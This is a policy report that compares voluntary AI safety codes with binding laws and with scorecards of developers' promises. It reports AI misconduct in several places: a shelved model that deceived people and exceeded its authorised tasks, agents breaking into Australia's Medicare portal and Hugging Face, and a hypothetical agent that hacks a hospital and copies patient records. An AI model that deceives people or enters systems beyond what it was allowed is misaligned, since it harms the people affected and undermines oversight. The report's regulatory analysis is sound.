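The last figure is the most worrying because an agent's ability to do damage depends heavily on what it can access, so testing the model alone can miss the main danger. Action I of the Code covers tool use, yet 18 of the 26 organisations with agents did not describe assessing it. Some may do so without having mentioned it, and others may use agents only for minor internal tasks. One very small firm described checking which tools each agent could access and what it could do without human action, so the practice does not require a large budget.

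### Scores for the White House commitments

Outside researchers can at least apply the same test to every company. Wang and colleagues did this for the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments, which the G7 probably drew on, and published their results in August 2025.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents up to December 31, 2024, showed that it met the standard, and 0 otherwise. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. The two agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

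The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it signed only in July 2024 and so had much less time than the others. The averages for each commitment differ even more, and most of the commitments can be compared with an action in the Hiroshima Code.

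| White House commitment | Closest action in the Hiroshima Code | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | VII | 92% |
| Public reports | III | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | VIII | 55% |
| Sharing information | IV | 53% |
| Red-teaming | I | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | IX | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | II | 34% |
| Security of model weights | VI | 17% or 23% |

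The top score is high partly because half of the companies had no audio or image models and passed automatically. The eight that had such models averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result in the table.

Wang and colleagues print two averages for weight security because they score the data company Palantir inconsistently. They give it 0 in one place, which makes the average 17 percent, and full marks in another, which makes it 23 percent. Weight security is the weakest area either way. Low scores here are also the hardest to interpret, since a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points without publishing anything obviously useful to a thief, so companies could safely disclose something about their security.

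Companies' scores varied widely by indicator. All 16 reported what their models could do, which customers want to know before they buy. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The study depends on public documents, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without disclosing it. The scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups,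 although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

An earlier check relied on the companies' own replies. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six answered. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and on reports by outsiders, which roughly matches their own results.

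### Whether the promises changed anything

A high score does not show that a company acted because of its promise. Companies have other reasons to test and secure their models, including customers' demands, fear of lawsuits and other countries' laws.

Some of the White House results fit the view that signatories were already doing much of what they promised. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. The extra two months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off date. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41 percent. Membership may help, but the members are also the richest developers and have the most staff to write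 public documents.

The study has no comparison group, because it covers only companies that signed. If similar companies that never signed had scored 50 percent on the same 30 indicators, the commitments would appear to have achieved little. A score of 20 percent would make the case for the commitments much stronger, though some of the gap might exist because careful companies may be more willing to sign. Scoring each signatory's documents from before July 2023 would also help. Nobody has published either comparison for the Hiroshima Code. Comparison is harder there because the Code has no signatories, so it is unclear which companies would belong in the comparison group.

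Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within six months of making a commitment and state what they changed because of it. The Reporting Framework could include a question about this. Even an answer that nothing changed, because the company was already taking the action, would be useful, since it would show which actions in the Code add to existing practice.

### Scores for safety frameworks

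The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish its thresholds and precautions in a safety framework in time for the Paris summit of February 2025.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. Ten came from the sixteen original signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were not assessed. Lacking a framework is less serious for any of them that had no frontier model.

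The researchers drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill many people. The criteria cover how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, reduce them, and govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so developers could improve considerably just by copying one another. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear statement of which capabilities would make the company pause development.

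A score of 35 percent measures a company's framework against standards borrowed from other industries, not the share of its promises that the company kept. Since the Seoul text does not require numerical thresholds, a company could comply fully and still score badly. The low scores are better evidence that the commitments require too little than that companies broke them. Frameworks are also only plans, and a company could write an excellent one and ignore it.

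The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has a wider scope. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received a D or slightly lower. The institute's campaign for a pause in AI development is a reason to read the grades with some caution, especially in areas that call for judgment. But the index ranks the leading American companies in nearly the same order as Wang and colleagues did with a very different method.

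All these scores predate the faster progress and the accidents of 2026, so they show how developers described their precautions when their systems were much weaker.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal found that it deceived people more often and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

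This is the kind of decision Action I is meant to produce. OpenAI tested the model before release, found a problem and did not release it. That decision is better evidence than any questionnaire answer, because OpenAI gave up something valuable while competitors kept selling their own models.

The case is less clear as evidence for the Hiroshima Code. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the model was or whether an earlier one would have failed too. The company had other reasons to be careful that month, including Florida's lawsuit, the recent attacks by its agents and the Joint Commitment, which it was about to sign. Any of these could have mattered more than the Code, a G7 text from 2023.

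The public record is also selective. A company can win praise by announcing that it has stopped a release, but it has no reason to announce that a model only just passed. One known case of restraint is therefore weak evidence of how often developers release models despite poor results. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI stated that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

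The Code calls for less disclosure about a shelved model than about a released one. The public reports under Action III concern new releases, so the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra did not need one. Yet other developers could learn a lot from an account of how a model deceived its testers. Action IV would cover sharing such an account, but the developer would decide how much to disclose and when.

### The Medicare breach

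In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

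If OpenAI did not notice the breach for months, the delay was mainly a failure of monitoring, which Action II of the Code covers. If it knew early and waited, the delay was a failure to share information with governments, which Action IV covers. The breach itself also raises a question under Action I, because a developer should find out before release whether an agent will enter systems it has no permission to use.

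It is hard to say that OpenAI violated the Code, because Action IV sets no deadline and three months is not clearly too long. Most people would still think that a government should hear promptly about a break-in at its own health portal. The lack of a deadline is therefore a gap in the guidance, and the case shows that gap at least as much as it shows a failure to follow the Code.

Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026) describes delays inside the Australian government as long as OpenAI's. That makes OpenAI's delay less unusual but hardly excuses it, because an agent that has entered one system may be entering others.

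The Medicare case was one of many. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Publishing them is in the spirit of Actions II and IV. Counting disclosed incidents is a poor way to rank developers, because a company that published nothing would look safer while being less open. The dates matter more, and they show that the public often waited months to learn about the incidents.

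*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that recent incidents came to light through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems AI agents had entered, and the developers themselves. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

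The shelved model and the Medicare breach both involved OpenAI in the same year, but one suggests that it followed the guidance and the other that it did not. OpenAI also came first in the White House study and filed with the OECD in both years, so a good record on paper evidently did not rule out a serious failure. This does not show that OpenAI is worse than developers that disclose less, because their failures may be unknown.

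### Fair competition

None of these reviews and scorecards measures how firms behave on fair competition, the ninth principle in Japan's Guidelines, so they cannot show whether developers follow it. Fair competition is not among the Reporting Framework's seven themes, the 30 White House indicators, the four areas of the framework study or the six areas of the *AI Safety Index*. This is understandable, since the scorers were testing safety promises and none of the Hiroshima Code's actions covers competition.

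Scoring developers would also be hard because the principle does not specify what conduct to look for. Researchers would have to write their own indicators, such as whether a developer gives customers notice before ending their access. They could check some of these in companies' terms of service, then use customer complaints to see whether companies follow those terms.

Investigations by competition authorities are the nearest substitute, but they cover only a few powerful firms and address the narrower question of whether conduct was lawful. The reviews of the Reporting Framework contain some evidence about how safety duties burden small firms. Of the 24 organisations in the first round, 18 had at least 250 employees. Bogen and colleagues heard that small firms often lacked the staff and policy knowledge to complete the questionnaire. Some specialised companies thought it was meant only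 for developers of large models. Others used it to advertise, producing detailed reports that made them look more mature than their size would suggest.

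## How the voluntary duties compare with binding law

A developer that ignores the Hiroshima Code faces no fine, while one that neglects its duties under the EU's AI Act can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. The duties also differ, and on some subjects the statutes require less than the Code recommends.

As of December 2026, binding extra duties for developers of advanced AI are in force in the European Union, California and South Korea. New York's take effect on January 1, 2027.

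### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act binds companies directly, without a national statute to implement it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with OECD and G20 recommendations, which are addressed to governments and create no legal duties for anyone. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU, so a developer in Tokyo has the same duties as one in Paris once it places its model on the EU market.

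Articles 51 to 56 cover general-purpose models, and the upper tier consists of those with "systemic risk". This means a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer of such a model has four extra duties under Article 55:

- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
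- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began on August 2, 2026, but models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the date for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

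### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how many days "undue delay" allows. The Code of Practice of July 2025 covers many such details. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies to the upper tier.

Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, go through the commitments one by one. Under the safety chapter, a signatory proceeds roughly as follows:

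1. It writes a framework with criteria for acceptable risk, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.
2. It identifies systemic risks and describes scenarios in which each could cause harm.
3. It tests the model and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with its criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, it has to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

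The signatory reviews the framework at least every 12 months. It also has independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched early and found nobody qualified.

The procedure resembles the Seoul commitments in that each developer still writes its own criteria, but here an authority reads them and can object. A developer that set a very lenient limit would have to defend it to officials who can fine it.

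The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

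#### What a signatory gains

A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code. The Commission also has to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information. A signatory can still be fined, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

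The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about 25 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

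The EU Code, unlike the Hiroshima Code, is best understood as an optional way to meet a legal duty. Meta has never filed a report under the Hiroshima Code with the OECD, and has faced no consequences. It also declined to sign the EU Code, but the Commission can still demand its test results for any model in the upper tier.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. Most of its duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a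 cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and secures unreleased weights. It must include summaries of its risk assessments in each model report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

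The legislature left the content of the framework to the developer. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers only have to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could publish a weak framework and still comply with the law.

But a developer must follow the framework it publishes. This gives legal force to promises that were voluntary before 2026. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required in that case and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that vague promises are hard to enforce here, as they are in consumer law. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version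 and a justification within 30 days.

The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation, and they can sue if it does. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on what the company has done. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

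Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has to report a deadly incident too, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to DWT, Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendment brought the law close to California's.

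California and New York require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, though Morrison Foerster describes them as fully identical. California requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York amendment, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them. An official in New York would therefore have better grounds for rejecting a vague document.

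The differences in supervision are larger. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, calls some of the provisions a marked departure from California's. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive reports and can write further rules, including reporting requirements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs.

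The act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so, which leaves less room to delay the report by continuing to investigate. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower clause, so employees depend on the state's general labour law.

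### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law has the shortest list of duties for the upper tier. Under Article 32, the developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act sets no specific deadline for reporting an incident.

The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the developer to correct it. A developer that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) once the grace period for fines ends. The government believed the upper tier was empty when the law took effect, and it may still be empty.

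### Federal attempts to override the states

A federal law could override the two American state laws, because under the US Constitution a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Since December 2025 the main attempts to block state AI laws have come from the executive branch, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally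 burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems.

EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this. Lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's law did not settle the question, because the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any judge had ruled.

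The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a debate over a broader draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released earlier that year. That draft would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the newer bill's duties, which depend on the developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports.

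The bill would also let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that disobeyed the order could have to pay up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, so the bill would limit the kind of informal pressure that OpenAI reported in the summer of 2026.

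The July version of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan called instead for a "floor" that would let states keep rules that protect the public better than the federal ones. If the federal deadline for incident reports were seven days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California could not keep its 15-day one. Whole statutes are harder to compare, since New York has the shorter deadline but California has the whistleblower protection.

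*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. At the end of November, there was still no federal statute overriding either state's law. Democrats take control of the House in January.

### The duties side by side

The table compares the upper tiers with the Hiroshima Code. In the EU column, "signatories" means companies that signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice.

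| Duty | Hiroshima Code | European Union | California | New York (from January 2027) | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Find and reduce risks, with seven kinds listed | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories set criteria in advance | Large developers publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | As in California, but "in detail" | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
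| Outside testing | Independent external tests | Testing required; signatories use outsiders, with exceptions | Large developers describe how they use outsiders | As in California | Not specified |
| Incident reports | Work towards sharing; no deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Monitor and respond; no deadline in the act |
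| Security | Protect weights, algorithms, servers and datasets | Protect the model and its infrastructure | Large developers describe how they secure unreleased weights | As in California | No separate duty |
| Publication | Report for each significant release | Summary of training content; signatories also publish safety summaries where necessary | Report for each new or substantially modified model; framework from large developers | As in California, plus a public list of large developers | Results go to the ministry |
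| Whistleblowers | Nothing | EU directive protects people who report breaches | Protection for risk staff | No clause | No clause |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | 30 million won for ignoring an order |
| Enforcing authority | None | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General and new state office | Ministry of Science and ICT |

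### What the laws add

Binding law mainly adds deadlines and an authority with a right to information. A deadline makes a late report easy to recognise, and Action IV of the Hiroshima Code sets none. The Commission can inspect a model even if its developer is unwilling to discuss it, but the OECD cannot.

The American laws rely more on publication and less on inspection. They ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which removes some of the doubt about whether ordinary consumer law covers such claims. Neither state gives officials a general power to test a model before release.

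A reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. In California and New York, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A signatory to the EU Code has five days to report such a theft, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 caused no known injury. Under California's definition, OpenAI therefore probably had to report it only if the agent had deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Action IV is wider than the statute because it covers security risks and dangerous capabilities even when nobody is harmed.

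### Where the Hiroshima Code is wider

The American definition of catastrophic risk excludes most societal harm. It probably wouldn't cover a model that systematically gave worse advice to women, or one that helped a party flood an election with false stories. Under Action I, developers should test for both risks. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cover them, although its Code of Practice focuses mainly on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

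The Hiroshima Code also includes subjects that the binding upper tiers leave out:

- **Provenance.** Action VII covers watermarks and labels. The EU, South Korea and California regulate these too, but through separate rules that also apply to less advanced systems.
- **Research on risk.** No upper tier has a counterpart to Action VIII, under which developers prioritize research and investment that reduce risks.
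- **Public benefit.** None tells developers to work on climate, health or education, as Action IX does. California's plan for a public computing cluster has a similar aim but gives the task to the state.

The G7 can easily include this extra breadth because it does not have to prove in court that anyone failed to prioritize education. The difference on outside testing matters more. The G7 plainly asks for independent external tests, while California's law only requires a large developer to describe how it approaches them and disclose how far outsiders were involved.

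The G7's preamble also says that organisations should not deploy systems that pose unacceptable, substantial risks. Neither American law contains such a rule. A large developer in California must consider its risk assessments when deciding on a release, but it can publish alarming results and still go ahead unless its own framework forbids the release.

### Size, secrecy and competition

None of the four laws has a general duty of fair competition like the one in Japan's Guidelines. The laws affect competition through exemptions, penalties and rules on secrecy.

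California and New York use revenue thresholds to spare smaller firms the heavier duties. New York also exempts its universities when they do academic research, whereas the G7 lets academic and public bodies endorse its Code. The EU has no revenue threshold. Small signatories can comply with its Code in simpler ways, but Kyrychenko and colleagues point out that the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to the upper tier.

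The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it can weigh most heavily on small firms. The €15 million maximum applies to any firm with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with €50 million in turnover, that would be 30 percent of turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so such a fine is unlikely, but investors may still worry about it.

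New York's fee could have a similar effect. The law divides the new office's costs among large developers "pro rata" but doesn't define the basis for the shares. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and ten developers pay equal shares. Each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a firm with $500 million in annual revenue but 0.001 percent for one with $100 billion. The office could avoid this problem by basing the shares on revenue when it writes its rules.

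New York's disclosure statements also require more of private companies than of listed ones. A private company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a listed company names only owners of at least 50 percent. The state therefore learns more about a start-up's backers than about those of its listed rivals.

The American and European rules all protect trade secrets. In California and New York, a developer may redact parts of a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or public safety. It has to explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. In the EU, the AI Office sees the signatory's full framework and has to keep it confidential. This leaves rivals with less to copy, but customers also have less information for comparing developers. California's legislature believed that more transparency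 can help competition, and a small developer with good test results would probably agree.

### One incident in three places

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue sells an agent based on a model that exceeds every compute threshold. While doing a routine task for a customer, the agent breaks into a hospital's network without being told to, damages its systems and copies 20,000 patient records. The hospital turns ambulances away and a patient dies. The developer learns of its model's role on March 1, while the hospital is still offline.

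If the hospital is in the EU, the developer has to report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. A developer that signed the Code of Practice has until March 3 if the disruption counts as "serious and irreversible", which is debatable if the hospital can restore its systems from backups. Otherwise, the March 6 deadline for a cyberattack probably applies. A developer that did not sign has to report without undue delay, and officials could use the Code's deadlines to interpret that requirement. The hospital has its own duties, including telling the data protection authority about the records within 72 hours. If the developer tells nobody, the Commission can fine it up to $300 million.

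**If the hospital is in California**, the incident probably counts as a loss of control that caused a death. The developer has until March 16 to tell the Office of Emergency Services. Because patients are still in danger, it must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The hospital must report the stolen records to the state's health department within 15 business days. If the developer makes neither of its reports, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Even if a court counted the two missed reports separately, the maximum penalty would be 0.02 percent of the developer's revenue.

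**If the hospital is in Japan**, no AI law requires the developer to tell anyone. The Hiroshima Code asks the developer to work towards reporting incidents, and under the AI Promotion Act it should cooperate if officials question it. Data protection law requires the hospital to report the leak to the Personal Information Protection Commission, normally within three to five days, and to inform the patients. If it doesn't, the commission can order it to comply, and ignoring the order is a crime. The developer faces no penalty under the AI rules for not reporting, though the patient's family could sue it for negligence.

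The hospital may not know which model broke into its network, or that other customers are using the same agent. The developer knows both, so it is better able to warn other hospitals.

California officials might learn of the death in Japan before Japanese officials do. SB 53 requires developers to report any critical safety incident involving their frontier models, and its definition of such an incident does not require the harm to happen in California. But the report is exempt from public records requests, and the statute lists only the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as bodies that may receive a copy.

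## The arguments for voluntary duties and for law

Japan and the US federal government have so far kept the extra duties for developers of advanced AI voluntary, but the European Union, South Korea and two American states have written them into law. Supporters of voluntary duties mainly argue that rules have to change as quickly as the technology, while those who favor law mainly argue that companies should not decide how much danger other people have to accept.

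### Japan's case for soft law

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry prefer soft law because they think legislation lags behind the technology and detailed rules might inhibit innovation. Letting firms choose the means also assumes that firms know better than officials which measures will work, although the ministries do not say so directly.

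They expect the market to supply some of the pressure that law would otherwise apply. They warn that a firm may lose business if society considers its precautions inadequate, and ask managers to treat AI governance as an investment rather than a short-term cost.

The ministries call their method "agile governance" and contrast it with governance by fixed rules and procedures. It is a repeated cycle of risk analysis, goal setting, system design, operation and evaluation. Suppose a firm develops an agent that handles refunds for online shops:

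1. The firm analyses the benefits and risks, including how shoppers might react to the agent.
2. It decides to go ahead and sets a goal: no more than 1 refund in 100 should be wrong.
3. It designs and runs a management system to meet that goal. For example, an employee approves every refund above $200. The firm also tells the shops about the goal and the results.
4. It evaluates the system, finds that 3 refunds in 100 are wrong, and tightens the controls.
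5. Some shops start using the agent to pay suppliers, which the original goal does not cover. The firm analyses the risks again and sets new goals.

The ministries want several groups to run this cycle in regulation and markets as well as inside companies. Agile governance is therefore compatible with binding law. California, for example, reviews its definitions every year.

The method is weakest inside a single firm, because the firm both sets the goal and judges the result. If the developer of the refund agent had accepted 5 errors in 100, it would have passed its own evaluation without changing anything. The ministries say risks should stay at levels "acceptable to stakeholders", but they give those stakeholders no power to reject a lenient goal.

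### Does guidance keep up better than law?

Governments can issue guidance faster than they can pass laws. The G7 wrote the Hiroshima Code in a little over five months, while the EU took three years to get from the first draft of the AI Act to the final text. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that soft law has developed "far quicker" than binding law, but that many of the texts overlap and compete. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025) gives the example of a start-up that develops a medical diagnosis model and cannot tell which guidance document takes precedence. This confusion can slow the start-up down, even though soft law was meant to avoid such delays.

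Guidance has less of an advantage when it comes to revision.

| Text | Type | First version | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | Voluntary | October 2023 | No revision of the eleven actions |
| Japan's Guidelines | Voluntary | April 2024 | Major revisions in March 2025 and March 2026 |
| EU compute threshold | Binding | June 2024 | None, despite calls for an update |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | December 2025 | Substantially rewritten in March 2026 |

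How quickly a text can be revised seems to depend more on how many parties have to agree than on whether it is binding. Two ministries can revise their own guidelines every year, but the whole G7 has to agree on a new Hiroshima Code. New York's legislature and governor rewrote a statute within about three months.

Yearly revision can also be too slow. Companies were selling AI agents in early 2025, but the ministries added material on them only in March 2026. In the same revision, the ministries softened their wording on the Hiroshima Code, so easy revision can weaken guidance as well as update it.

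Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, used the argument about delay against earlier proposals for legislation. Duball reported that Johnson said technological progress and the lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the ideas of a House task force on AI. Detailed technical rules do go out of date quickly, but a duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours does not, because it doesn't depend on how the model works.

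### Do binding duties slow development?

The best evidence that regulation can suppress innovation comes from data protection. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the European law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. But that law affected a huge number of small apps, while the upper tier of AI duties covers a few companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

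Data protection rules have also delayed AI products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, two months later than in most of the world, because Ireland's regulator wanted more information about privacy. The following year Meta withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

There is much less evidence about the extra duties for developers of advanced AI. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, and the leading companies have kept releasing stronger models rapidly. The laws may still have delayed some releases, but it is hard to tell because they cover nearly every leading developer, which leaves few others for comparison. A lawsuit has had a more visible effect. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida's attorney general asked a judge to restrict them.

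Safety duties are also meant to cause some delay. If a developer needs two weeks to test a model properly, the test takes two weeks whether a statute or the Hiroshima Code calls for it. OpenAI's own stricter requirements slowed its releases in 2026. Law burdens developers with paperwork and legal uncertainty, but it also delays companies that would otherwise have skipped the test, which is a benefit if the test was worth doing.

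### Do developers know best?

President Trump said that it was hard for outsiders to get into frontier models because "they're very complex", according to Duball. Developers know far more than officials about their own models, and they devised many of the methods that governments now ask for. Under an "if-then commitment", for example, a company promises to have certain safeguards ready if its model reaches a certain capability. In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an author who had helped to develop these commitments argued for more experiments with them by more institutions, which the author expected would lead to a mature framework sooner.

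But a company can know about a risk and still fail to act. In September 2026 the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu reported. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends taking away OpenAI leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews severe risks.

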